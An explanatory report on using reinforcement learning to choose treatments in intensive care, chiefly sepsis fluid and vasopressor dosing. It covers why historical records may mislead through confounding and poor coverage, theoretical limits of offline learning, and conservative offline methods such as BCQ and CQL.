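# Reinforcement learning in high-stakes clinical care: from historical records to learning on patients, and the risk limits this requires

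## What does it mean for a treatment policy to learn from records or on patients?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns a rule for making a series of decisions, with the aim of getting good results over the whole series. Doctors make many such series of decisions, adjusting fluids, insulin, chemotherapy and ventilator settings as a patient's condition changes. In games and robotics, the algorithm usually learns by trial and error. An error in treating a very sick patient may be fatal, so medical researchers have mostly used the records of past patients instead. Researchers don't yet know whether records are enough, or under what limits an algorithm might instead learn while treating patients.

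Sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure, is the field's standard example. Its most severe form, septic shock, kills 35 to 50% of patients, according to *Administration of methylene blue in septic shock*. Suppose a 70-kilogram patient arrives in intensive care with septic shock. The patient's blood pressure has fallen and the organs are short of blood. Besides antibiotics, doctors have two main treatments: intravenous fluid, which fills the circulation, and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Many doctors follow the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), which suggest at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, or 2.1 litres for this patient. The guidelines recommend an initial target of 65 mm Hg for mean arterial pressure, with norepinephrine as the first vasopressor. If the organs are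 still short of blood after that, they suggest either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid, depending on the patient and the hospital. Doctors still have to choose a specific dose, and choose again a few hours later.

### One patient as a decision problem

Researchers have to define the parts of this problem before giving it to an algorithm. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) uses a typical set-up. It divides each patient's stay into equal steps, which in this field are usually four hours long. The *state* is the patient's condition at a given step, estimated from 38 features such as vital signs, laboratory results and age. The *action* is the treatment during that step. Sun and Tang use five levels each for fluid and vasopressor dose, which makes 25 possible actions. For four-hour steps, the fluid levels include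 none, under 500 millilitres, and two litres or more. A *policy* is a rule for choosing one of those actions based on what clinicians know about the patient.

The *reward* is a number that scores what happens. Here it is 100 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, with nothing along the way. Adding up the rewards from all the steps gives the *return*:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k r_k$$

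Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get. Sun and Tang learn their policies with $\gamma = 0.99$. At that setting, the 100-point reward for our patient's survival adds about 83 points to the sum if it comes at the twentieth step. With $\gamma = 0.95$ it would add only about 38. *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* also uses 0.99, and interprets it clinically to mean that a late death matters nearly as much as an early one. A policy's *value* is the average return it would produce over many patients, and learning is the search for a policy with the highest value.

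Each of these definitions affects what the policy learns. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes an algorithm whose only decision was when to put a patient on a breathing tube. The learned policy used the tube noticeably more often than clinicians did. The algorithm had learned to identify patients who needed more care, and the tube was the only treatment it could choose. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors as options, the overuse disappeared.

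The reward can go wrong in a similar way. A reward for survival comes late and only once, so some researchers add SOFA, a running score of organ failure. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its sepsis reward on SOFA and points out that the score partly depends on the vasopressor dose. A policy could therefore improve the score by lowering the dose, without making the patient healthier.

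### Why one good decision at a time is not enough

If the algorithm chose whatever would most improve blood pressure over the next hour, it might well give our patient more fluid at this step and again at the next. But fluid helps only briefly, and its harm develops slowly. *The time course of fluid responsiveness* describes an experiment in which patients with septic shock received half a litre over ten minutes. When the infusion ended, 53% were pumping clearly more blood with each heartbeat. Twenty minutes later, only about half of those responders still were, though this figure is less certain because nobody repeated the formal test at that point.

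The fluid itself does not disappear as quickly. It can leak into the tissues, where swelling impairs the organs, and impaired organs retain more fluid. *Principles of fluid management and stewardship in septic shock* calls this a vicious cycle and puts the threshold for fluid overload at 10% of body weight, or a net gain of seven litres for our patient. No single bag of fluid is enough to reach that threshold. A patient whose heart responds to fluid may still not tolerate it. *Venous congestion from a vascular waterfall perspective* notes that raised pressure in the veins can harm the kidney even while the heart's output improves.

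The dose at hour 4 changes which doses are safe at hour 20, which makes the problem sequential. This also makes it hard to assign credit to individual decisions, because a patient may go through 20 decisions and have only one outcome, with no indication of which decision mattered. Gottesman and colleagues point out that death may come days after the decisions that contributed to it, and that meeting a blood-pressure target may not correlate closely with survival.

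### What the record leaves out

The algorithm has only the data that someone measured and entered or that a monitor stored. Sun and Tang therefore treat the patient's true state as "latent and unobservable" and train a neural network to estimate it from the history of measurements and treatments. For example, whether our patient would respond to another half litre of fluid is part of the true state, but it appears in the record only if someone tested for it. The treatments are uncertain too. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that a recorded action may be a doctor's order rather than a drug the patient received.

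A learned treatment policy can depend heavily on how the patient's state is estimated. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' current measurements into 100 groups, treated each group as a state, and learned a sepsis policy. They then repeated the sorting four times with the same data and algorithm, changing only the random starting point. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. This way of summarizing the patient's state was deliberately simple, and better ones exist.

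Timing also causes problems, because nurses and doctors act when something happens, while researchers usually average the record into regular blocks of, for example, four hours. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, examined how this affects data on intensive-care patients receiving insulin infusions. If a patient's glucose jumps at 9:40 and a nurse raises the insulin at 9:50, both events can fall in the same block. The standard method then pairs the insulin with glucose readings from the block before, so the jump looks like a result of the extra insulin. Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70% of such pairs in real patient records. They then trained policies in a diabetes simulator, and every policy trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician who had supplied the data.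 A simulator is simpler than a hospital, so the size of the effect may not be the same in a hospital.

### Three situations that are easy to confuse

"AI learns to treat sepsis" could describe any of three quite different things.

*Learning from records*, or offline reinforcement learning, is the most common approach. The algorithm uses a fixed set of past cases to search for a better policy, and no patient's treatment changes while it does so. The data reflect the behaviour policy, meaning the way clinicians actually chose treatments at the time. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, stress that those choices may not have been the best available, since doctors work with limited time and conflicting evidence, and patients have their own preferences. The risk to patients at this stage is indirect,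 because it comes from the chance that someone may later trust a wrong result.

*Using a frozen policy on patients* means that its output can affect someone's dose. A frozen policy still responds to the patient. When our patient's pressure drops at hour 8, the policy takes in the new reading and may recommend more norepinephrine. But the rule that connects readings to doses stays fixed, so the thousandth patient gets the same rule as the first. Investigators may test a frozen policy in a randomised trial, which is an experiment on patients, but the algorithm itself never selects a dose to learn from the result.

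In *online learning on patients*, the algorithm's choices for current patients produce the data that update it, so the rule changes as patients are treated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for one group of patients estimated survival is 70% with a higher vasopressor dose, based on 2,000 patients, and 66% with another litre of fluid, based on only 30. An algorithm that always takes the option with the better estimate will choose the vasopressor every time. If true survival with fluid is 74%, the algorithm will never correct its estimate, because it never collects more data on fluid. The remedy is exploration, which means giving some patients fluid partly to learn its effect, although the vasopressor looks better on present evidence. As far as anyone can tell beforehand, each of those patients has a four-percentage-point lower chance of survival, and any benefit from the knowledge goes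 mostly to people who fall ill later.

That trade explains why researchers have kept to records, though they differ on how strictly to rule out exploration on patients. Nambiar and colleagues write that safety concerns "forbid" direct exploration of treatments on patients. Frost and colleagues make the weaker claim that the risks are unjustifiable outside a formal trial. Their claim allows for exploration within a trial, under a protocol and supervision, and most of the debate is about whether that is a real option. In practice, few policies have been tested on patients. Of 50 offline studies published between 2016 and 2026 that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 evaluated their policies only on historical data, two used simulators, and three ran prospective human trials.

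Periodic retraining blurs the boundary between learning from records and learning on patients. A hospital might use a frozen policy for a year, retrain it on that year's patients, and freeze it again. The policy doesn't change during the year, but over several years its own choices shape the data used to update it. This makes it a slow form of online learning, even if nobody planned to explore.

### How much authority the algorithm has

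Whether a policy keeps learning is a separate question from whether anyone checks its decisions before they affect the patient. Zhao notes that some systems only generate hypotheses, some support a clinician and some control a device. A fourth arrangement, between support and control, could let the system act unless someone overrules it.

Researchers use a policy with the least authority only as a source of ideas. For example, they might notice that it recommends starting vasopressors earlier than doctors do, and design an ordinary trial of early vasopressors. An advisory system displays a suggested dose, which takes effect only if a clinician enters it. A system that acts unless overruled announces the new dose and changes the pump setting at a set time if nobody cancels. A system that acts alone changes the pump setting without clinician input.

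A system that only recommends dose changes can look almost identical in a demonstration to one that makes them unless overruled, because a human can say no to both. But if the nurse is busy with another patient and doesn't respond, only the second system changes the dose.

The policy that patients receive also differs somewhat from the advisory policy, because clinicians accept some suggestions, modify or delay others and ignore the rest. Zhao describes the result as a joint human–AI policy. Clinicians may also rely too heavily on the advice. Online learning is further complicated because doctors tend to veto suggestions that look wrong for a particular patient, often for reasons that are not recorded. Vetoes protect the patient, but they also reintroduce confounding, where something influences both the treatment and the outcome. An algorithm that chose its own treatments could have avoided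 this.

### What makes care high-stakes

Zhao's rule of thumb is that a system should need more evidence behind it the more immediate and irreversible its actions are. In this report, care is high-stakes when a wrong choice can cause severe, irreversible harm, or harm that appears too late to guide treatment, and when there are few later chances to correct the mistake.

A vasopressor dose meets this description. The drugs wear off quickly, which lets doctors adjust them finely, but the damage they cause may be permanent. Too much constriction can cut off blood to the gut, fingers or skin, and the protocol of a current trial, *Early multimodal vasopressor strategy in septic shock (TRICYCLE)*, lists all three among the effects to watch for. *Vasopressor‐Associated Limb Ischemia Resulting in Quadruple Amputation in Suspected Septic Shock* reports that about 0.25% of patients on these drugs lose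 blood supply to their limbs, and that up to 70% of the survivors among them need an amputation. Too little vasopressor is also dangerous, because low pressure deprives the organs of blood, so doctors can't be cautious simply by giving less.

A patient who survives but loses hands or feet still earns the full reward of 100. Even if the designers subtract points for amputation, it occurs in only 0.25% of treated patients, or one in 400, so an algorithm could treat several hundred people before encountering a case. The records also do not show which doses are too high. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that only 17% of patients survived in one study of very high doses, but adds that the patients given such doses may already have been the sickest.

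An algorithm that texts people reminders to take a walk can learn by trial and error. If a message is badly timed, the person ignores it, and the algorithm can try a different hour the next day. It gets feedback the same day and can make hundreds of attempts per person. The harms are real but mild: Zhao mentions that people tire of repeated messages, and that silence may mean they have stopped paying attention altogether. Online learning is already common in this kind of work, as *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes. The same learning rule could in principle run an infusion pump, but a patient in septic shock has perhaps 20 dose decisions in all, and some of the harm from a bad one is permanent.

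## Why might records be unable to show which treatment is best?

Exploration could cost some patients in septic shock a limb or their lives, so anyone who proposes it has to explain why the records of past patients aren't enough. The argument goes like this:

1. A policy can improve on current care only by sometimes choosing a different treatment from the one doctors would have chosen.
2. Doctors choose treatments for reasons that also affect the outcome, and the records leave some of those reasons out. A difference in outcomes between treated and untreated patients may therefore have little to do with the treatment.
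3. Doctors almost never give certain treatments to certain patients, so the records contain little evidence about what would happen if they did.
4. A new policy changes how patients' conditions develop, so it soon has to choose treatments for kinds of patients the records hardly contain.
5. To find a better policy, then, someone has to treat patients differently and see what happens.

Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, similarly argues that finding the best treatment takes either experiments, where the main obstacle is ethical, or past data combined with strong assumptions, some of which nobody can verify from the data. The first four steps hold up well for serious illness. The fifth is often true too, but it doesn't imply that an algorithm must do the experimenting.

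### When doctors treat the sickest patients most

Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients, half with a severe form of a disease and half with a mild form. A drug lowers the death rate from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 8% in mild ones. Doctors sensibly give it to 80% of patients with the severe form and 20% of those with the mild form.

| | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
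|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 320 | 200 | 100 |
| Mild | 200 | 16 | 800 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 336 (33.6%) | 1,000 | 180 (18%) |

The drug helps both groups, yet the death rate is almost twice as high among the patients who got it. If the records include severity, the remedy is simple. Researchers compare severe patients with severe patients and mild with mild, then average the results over the hospital's whole mix of patients:

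$$P(\text{death if everyone gets } t) = \sum_z P(z)\, P(\text{death} \mid t, z)$$

Here $t$ is the treatment and $z$ is severity. The formula gives a death rate of 24% with the drug and 30% without it. The drug therefore prevents six deaths per 100 patients, although the raw comparison makes it appear to cause nearly 16.

If nobody recorded severity, an algorithm has only the bottom row of the table, and it will learn to withhold the drug. With records from two million patients, the death rates would still be 33.6% with the drug and 18% without it, and only the margin of error would shrink. A better algorithm wouldn't help either. Imagine a second hospital where all the patients are alike, doctors give the drug to a random half of them, and it raises deaths from 18% to 33.6%. Its records would look exactly like the first hospital's. Everyone should get the drug in the first hospital and nobody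 should in the second, but no algorithm could work out from the records which hospital they came from.

Adjusting for a rough measure of severity can leave most of the distortion in place. Suppose the chart classifies 80% of severe patients and 80% of mild patients correctly. After researchers adjust for the chart's classification, the drug still appears to raise deaths from about 21% to 31%, and only about a quarter of the distortion is gone. Some methods make better use of imperfect proxies for a hidden factor. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) tests one in a simulated intensive care unit, where patients at high hidden risk get more aggressive treatment than others with the same recorded condition. The corrected model predicted more accurately than the uncorrected one from the second step on. But such methods need assumptions about how the proxies relate to the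 hidden factor.

Severity can distort a study even when the data include it. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used a Korean stroke registry to learn policies for prescribing drugs that prevent clots. The reward was based mainly on patients' disability three months later. In 44,894 patients, the learned policy appeared to do better than the doctors, with a p-value of 0.0002 in the most favourable version. But disability at three months depends heavily on the stroke's initial severity. Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability from information that didn't include treatment, and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. After this and a similar correction for early deterioration, the policy's advantage had fallen by three-quarters, and Rhee could no longer distinguish it from zero.

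In principle, the subtraction should not change the comparison, because the same prediction is subtracted from both policies' averages. The fall suggests that the original evaluation confused the effects of prognosis with those of treatment. The test is imperfect, because Rhee's corrected reward also dropped a penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery, and the correction may have removed up to about 27% of any real benefit. But even before the correction, the apparent gain was only about 6% of the smallest clinically important change in disability.

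### Treatments and patients that the records hardly contain

Theorists measure coverage with a ratio:

$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

The numerator is how often a patient would be in state $s$ and receive treatment $a$ under the new policy $\pi$, and the denominator is how often that combination occurs in the records. If a combination would account for 10% of decisions under the new policy but accounts for 0.1% of those in the records, the ratio is at least 100. If the combination never occurs in the records, the ratio is infinite, and any conclusion about it is extrapolation.

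*POLAR* (2025) attributes poor coverage in medicine to guidelines, doctors' preferences and limited resources. Some of these causes can reflect good care. In Rhee's registry, over 80% of recent patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, received the recommended anticoagulant, which left few similar patients without the drug to compare them with. Across the whole registry, the most common treatment was 35 times as frequent as the rarest.

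Coverage shrinks quickly when there are many decisions in a row. Suppose that at each of 20 decisions there is an 80% chance that the doctor did what the new policy would have done. Only about 1.2% of patients would have received the policy's treatment from start to finish. If the chance is 50%, the share is about one in a million. Algorithms can combine evidence from different patients who each match the policy for only part of their treatment, but this relies on each patient's state being described correctly.

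The policy also changes which states patients end up in. Suppose it restricts fluid and starts norepinephrine early, so that by hour 12 our 70-kilogram patient is on a high dose after only half a litre of fluid. Most patients in the records who reached that dose had received several litres first. Some of the few who hadn't may have been given less fluid because they had heart failure, so the policy may have to choose our patient's next dose from the records of people with a different illness.

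Zhao points out that a model can be accurate in a new hospital and still fail on the states that patients reach once the policy has changed their treatment. Testing it on more ordinary records won't reveal this, because doctors chose the treatments in those records. Hidden confounding, poor coverage and differences between sites also tend to occur together, so *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) treats them as one problem.

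### The assumptions under which records are enough

Statisticians have worked out conditions under which records can still show which treatment is best, and three of them matter most here.

*Consistency* means that a patient's outcome is the one the recorded treatment would produce under the new policy. It fails when the same entry covers different treatments. Half a litre of fluid over ten minutes and half a litre over four hours may appear as the same dose, and a category such as "two litres or more" combines amounts with quite different risks. It also fails when the record contains an order that nobody carried out.

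*No unmeasured confounding* means that among patients with the same recorded history, the choice of treatment was as good as random. In symbols, $Y^a$ is independent of $A_k$ given $H_k$, where $H_k$ is the recorded history up to decision $k$, $A_k$ is the treatment given, and $Y^a$ is the outcome the patient would have under treatment $a$. This is hard to believe in intensive care. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* lists factors its data may have missed, including efforts to remove the source of the infection, decisions about antibiotics, and clinicians' judgment.

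When a family and doctors agree to stop aggressive treatment and give only comfort care, staff withdraw the drugs and the patient usually dies soon afterwards. If the data don't include that decision, the withdrawal looks like an ordinary dosing choice. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* warns that a policy learned from such data may recommend withdrawing treatment from patients who could survive.

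*Positivity* is the assumption that, for each patient history, doctors sometimes gave the treatment the policy would choose, so that $P(A_k = a \mid H_k) > 0$. This assumption fails when a drug is dangerous for some patients, because doctors avoid giving it to them. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) argues for building treatment rules from past data, using the example of choosing hepatitis C drugs for people who also have HIV. But it warns that if the data don't record which patients a drug would endanger, the "optimal" rule could leave patients worse off than current practice.

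The obvious way to reduce confounding is to record more about each patient, but this leaves fewer patients with the same history to compare. Even if 38 measurements are each recorded only as "high" or "low", there are about 275 billion possible combinations.

Researchers can roughly check positivity by counting how often similar patients received each treatment. They can't detect unmeasured confounding this way, because the records don't include the variable responsible. Algorithms that stay close to what doctors did reduce the danger from poor coverage, but they don't remove confounding. The glucocorticoid study reports this limitation in its own method.

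Researchers can calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain a result away. The usual measure is the *E-value*, the smallest risk ratio that the factor would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome. *ABC'S of AI* discusses a 2025 study of more than 14,000 patients, which projected 19% lower odds of death if a learned policy had guided when to start the drug vasopressin. The E-value was 1.46. In the example above, severe patients were four times as likely as mild ones to get the drug and five times as likely to die, so a hidden factor much weaker than severity in that example could account for the vasopressin result. A high E-value doesn't prove that a result is real. Rhee's most favourable result still faded, although its E-value was 18.37, calculated using an unusual conversion.

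### What theorists have proved

There is also a mathematical case for online learning. Learning from a fixed dataset can take vastly more data than learning by interaction, even in an easier problem than the hospital's, one in which the record contains every state and treatment exactly.

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) shows that the amount of recorded data a learner needs can grow exponentially with the number of features used to predict a treatment's value. This happens for some problems even when all of the following conditions hold. The learner knows that the value is a weighted sum of $d+1$ known features, and only has to find the weights. Someone who understands the problem plans the best possible dataset in advance, and the dataset includes the exact reward and the exact probabilities of what happens next for every treatment in it. With $d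 = 20$ and the discount factor of 0.99 from the sepsis example, Zanette's bound is more than 70 billion recorded decisions, whereas an online learner can solve the same problem by trying 21 policies.

For example, each treatment could be a mixture of 20 drugs. Only mixtures very close to one unknown recipe can help patients, and even those might not. Patients' responses to other mixtures reveal the recipe. An online learner tries 20 mixtures, works out the recipe, and then tests it. A learner with a fixed dataset can also work out the recipe but can't test it, so it can't determine whether the recipe works unless the dataset happens to include a mixture that close. There are far too many possible recipes to include them all in advance.

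The theorem applies to problems with no fixed end, where later rewards count for less. Zanette notes that if treatment stops after $H$ decisions, $d \times H$ exact observations are enough. A hospital stay ends, so the theorem doesn't transfer directly to intensive care.

In Zanette's problem no dataset of reasonable size has good coverage. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that even good coverage may not be enough. In their example the coverage ratio is at most 16, and the learner starts with only two candidate value functions, one of which is correct. The only real decision is between treatment A, whose result is known, and treatment B, which puts the patient into one of a huge number of intermediate conditions. The dataset mixes these conditions with others that B never causes, and nothing in it shows which are which. Foster and colleagues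 chose the numbers so that the pooled outcomes look the same whether B is better or worse than A.

The learner can separate the mixture only by seeing the same conditions repeatedly, so the data it needs grow with the cube root of the number of conditions. For conditions made up of 38 measurements, each in one of ten bands, the bound is more than 200 billion records. An online learner gives B to some patients and counts the results, and the number of patients it needs doesn't depend on the number of conditions.

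Foster and colleagues' first theorem relies on data containing conditions that no treatment leads to, which real datasets arguably would not contain. Their second theorem covers data from policies someone could actually follow. For such data, the amount needed grows either with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage ratio or the length of the problem.

Both theorems of Foster and colleagues assume data made up of isolated steps, whereas hospitals have each patient's whole stay. In *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024) proved that the number of stays needed no longer explodes when the data contain whole stays. Their proof assumes that the data cover everything any policy could do, and that the value of every policy is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. The guarantee still requires a large number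 of stays, proportional to $C^4H^7d^4/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error. For $H = 20$ decisions and $d = 20$ features, $H^7d^4$ alone is about 200 trillion. The guarantee only establishes how many stays are enough, and the true requirement could be far lower.

Under weaker assumptions, records may again be unable to show which treatment is best. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that even estimating how good one policy is can take data exponential in the number of decisions if the learner can represent only that policy's value. This holds even when the records cover whole stays. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, found that when data cover only what the best policy would do, learning can still fail under a stronger assumption that theorists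 often use. But their bound on the data needed is large only if the best and next-best treatments are almost tied in some state. A clear gap between the two, together with other conditions, makes learning from records possible again.

These results all concern worst cases. They prove that good coverage and a correct set of candidate value functions don't guarantee success, but nobody has shown that sepsis resembles the hard examples. For intensive care, confounding is the stronger reason to doubt the records, because it can make an algorithm favor the wrong treatment even in a single choice between two.

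### Finding experiments in data that already exist

Doctors treat similar patients differently, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the patient. Suppose the 2,000 patients in the severity example are split between two hospitals with the same mix of cases, and neither hospital records severity. Doctors at the first hospital like the drug and give it to 90% of severe patients and 30% of mild ones, while doctors at the second give it to 70% and 10%. Overall, the first hospital gives the drug to 60% of its patients and has a death rate of 25.2%, while the second gives it to 40% and has a death rate of 26.4%. Giving the drug to 20 more patients in every 100 therefore prevents 1.2 deaths. That equals six deaths prevented per 100 patients treated, which is the drug's true effect in the example.

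Here the hospital serves as an *instrumental variable*, meaning that it affects who gets treated but doesn't affect the outcome in any other way. The second condition is hard to meet. If the first hospital also has slightly better nursing, that alone could explain 1.2 fewer deaths per 100 patients. By a standard rule of thumb, the method also needs about 21,000 patients per hospital to detect the difference reliably, while a trial that gave the drug to everyone in one group and nobody in the other would need about 900 per group.

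Rhee tried this approach on the stroke registry and rejected it because the instrument affected outcomes in ways other than through the treatment. Rhee also considered comparing changes over time between groups of patients, but the groups had not been following parallel trends beforehand.

Another option is *target trial emulation*. Researchers write the protocol for the trial they would like to run, including who is eligible, which treatments to compare and when follow-up starts, then imitate it as closely as the records allow. This prevents some serious mistakes. For example, if one group consists of patients who got a vasopressor by hour 12, those who started at hour 12 must have survived until then, which makes the drug look better than it is. *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy* explains how to extend the method to repeated decisions by defining eligibility and treatment options again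 at each one, using only what clinicians knew by then. *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions* recommends emulation for questions about when to start a heart-support device, but acknowledges that nobody has tested the recommendation in that field. Emulation doesn't supply a variable that nobody recorded, so it would not solve the problem in the severity example.

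Past randomised trials can supply some of the missing evidence. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) combines 630 simulated trial participants with 1,000 simulated patients from ordinary care to learn rules for treating chronic back pain. Its best rule did slightly better than the simulated doctors, and considerably better when those doctors were simulated as making worse choices. *Deconfounded Warm-Start Thompson Sampling with Applications to Precision Medicine* (2025) uses records to identify which patient characteristics matter, so that a later experiment can be smaller, and calls combining records with experimental data "a fundamental necessity". But an old trial covers only the treatments it compared, in the patients it enrolled. For example, a trial of early against late vasopressors can't show which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor is best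 at hour 16.

### Who has to do the experimenting

If none of this is enough and the hospital needs new evidence about the drug, investigators could toss a coin for each of the 2,000 patients to decide who receives it. Each group would then contain about 500 severe and 500 mild patients, and about 24% of the treated and 30% of the untreated would die. This works even if nobody records severity, although the investigators then won't learn that severe patients benefit five times as much as mild ones. The experiment doesn't use a learning algorithm. Weisenthal describes exploration in reinforcement learning as the counterpart of randomisation in medicine, and randomisation removes the confounding whether a person or an algorithm does it.

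Much the same is true of the theorems. In Foster and colleagues' example, the "online" solution is to give treatment B to some patients and count the results, which is an ordinary trial. In Zanette's example, the first 20 mixtures can be fixed in advance and only the last has to be chosen based on their results, so two successive studies would be enough.

Ordinary trials can also test sequences of decisions. In a *sequential multiple assignment randomised trial*, or SMART, investigators randomise each patient again at later decision points, with odds they set beforehand. *Smart Imitator* describes these trials as an alternative source of data for reinforcement learning, but says cost, complexity and ethical concerns make them difficult to run.

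The case for an algorithm that explores therefore also depends on ordinary trials being too slow or exposing too many patients to inferior treatments. At about 900 patients per group, a trial comparing all 25 sepsis actions at a single decision would need 22,500 patients, and there may be 20 decisions. An algorithm that moved away from poor options early might need fewer. Treatments and patients also change over time. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue for repeated cycles in which a system learns online, researchers analyse the data, and an improved system replaces it. Their survey covers systems that try to influence or support people's behaviour, such as health apps, where a bad decision usually does much less harm than it does in intensive care.

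Investigators can learn a policy from records, freeze it, and compare it as a whole with usual care in a two-group trial, instead of testing every choice separately. That would show whether the policy helps, however many choices it contains. If it were no better than usual care, investigators couldn't tell from the overall result which choices to change, and they would have to decide whether to run another trial or let the algorithm start learning from the patients it treats.

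## How do offline methods avoid exploring on patients?

Offline methods learn from a fixed set of records, so no patient receives a dose just to teach the algorithm. But the best-known learning algorithms depend on trial and error to correct their mistakes. Without it, they tend to favor treatments with very little evidence. Most offline methods try to prevent this by keeping the policy close to what clinicians already do.

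### Why the least-tested dose can look best

The usual starting point is *Q-learning*. The algorithm keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the return if a patient in state $s$ gets treatment $a$ now and the best treatment at every later step. It goes through the recorded steps, each with a state, a treatment, a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$, and moves $Q(s,a)$ toward a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

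The maximum covers every possible treatment in the next state, including those that clinicians almost never gave to such patients.

Suppose clinicians gave a common dose 950 times in one patient state, and 80% of the patients survived. They gave a rare dose five times in the same state, and all five patients survived. If this is the last decision and survival earns a reward of 1, Q-learning scores the rare dose at 100% and the common one at 80%, so it chooses the rare dose.

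Five survivors are weak evidence. If true survival with the rare dose were only 60%, five patients in a row would still survive about 8% of the time. The sepsis problem has 25 possible actions, which makes such a streak more likely to occur somewhere. If 24 of them had each been tried on five patients and had a true survival rate of 60%, there would be an 86% chance that all five patients survived with at least one of them. An algorithm that takes the maximum would then choose that action over a common dose with a true survival rate of 80%.

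Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the underlying problem extrapolation error. An estimate for a poorly represented treatment may be too low or too high, but the algorithm uses the maximum estimate, which favors those that are too high. The inflated estimate then becomes part of the target for the previous step, so an error at hour 16 spreads to hour 12 and hour 8. Online learning tends to correct the error because the algorithm tries the treatment and gets a worse result than it predicted, but an algorithm limited to fixed records can't try the treatment.

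Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated hopping robot. They trained two copies of one algorithm on identical data, but only one copy chose the actions that produced the data. The other performed much worse in every trial. When they instead trained the algorithm on a million steps from an expert, it soon switched to actions the expert hadn't taken and failed to learn the task.

The general remedy is *pessimism*, which scores each treatment by a cautious estimate instead of the most likely one. All five patients given the rare dose survived, so its one-sided 95% lower bound is the survival rate $p$ at which that would happen only 5% of the time. Solving $p^5 = 0.05$ gives about 55%. The bound for the common dose is about 78%, because 950 records give a much more precise estimate. A pessimistic method therefore keeps the common dose.

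That is sensible on this evidence, but it can rule out a good treatment. Suppose the rare dose saves 90% of patients. Its lower bound would typically pass 78% only after about 40 records, which would take roughly 7,600 patients in this state at the rate clinicians have been using the dose. If all clinicians follow the pessimistic policy, the bound will never pass 78%, because nobody will give the rare dose again.

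### Four ways of staying close to the records

When a patient's state includes dozens of measurements, few patients share exactly the same one, so researchers usually estimate the values with a neural network. They rarely calculate a separate lower bound for every dose, so the network's training has to make its estimates cautious.

**Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ)** removes treatments that clinicians seldom chose. The original version handles continuous actions. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give a simpler one for a fixed list of actions. It first estimates $\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$, the probability that clinicians would choose treatment $a$ in state $s$, and allows only treatments that satisfy

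$$\frac{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)}{\max_{a'} \pi_\beta(a' \mid s)} > \tau$$

Q-learning then takes its maximum over the treatments that remain. With $\tau = 0.1$, a dose remains only if it is more than a tenth as common as the most common one. The rare dose is about 0.5% as common, so the algorithm excludes it. Setting $\tau$ to 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, while setting it near 1 gives a policy that imitates clinicians.

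The rule depends on the share of cases in which clinicians chose a dose, not the number of records. A dose given to two out of ten patients passes, even though two records are very little evidence, while one given to 5,000 out of a million may fail. The proof that BCQ does at least as well as the behaviour policy assumes that the same treatment in the same state always has the same result, which isn't true of patients.

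**Conservative Q-learning (CQL)** leaves every treatment available but lowers the estimated value of those with little support. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training objective. When evaluating a policy $\pi$, the algorithm minimizes, on average over the recorded states,

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\beta}\left[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\right]$$

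The last term fits the value estimates to their targets. The first term lowers the estimated values of treatments the new policy would choose and raises those of treatments clinicians chose, and $\alpha$ controls the strength of both effects. If the new policy matches the clinicians' policy, the effects cancel.

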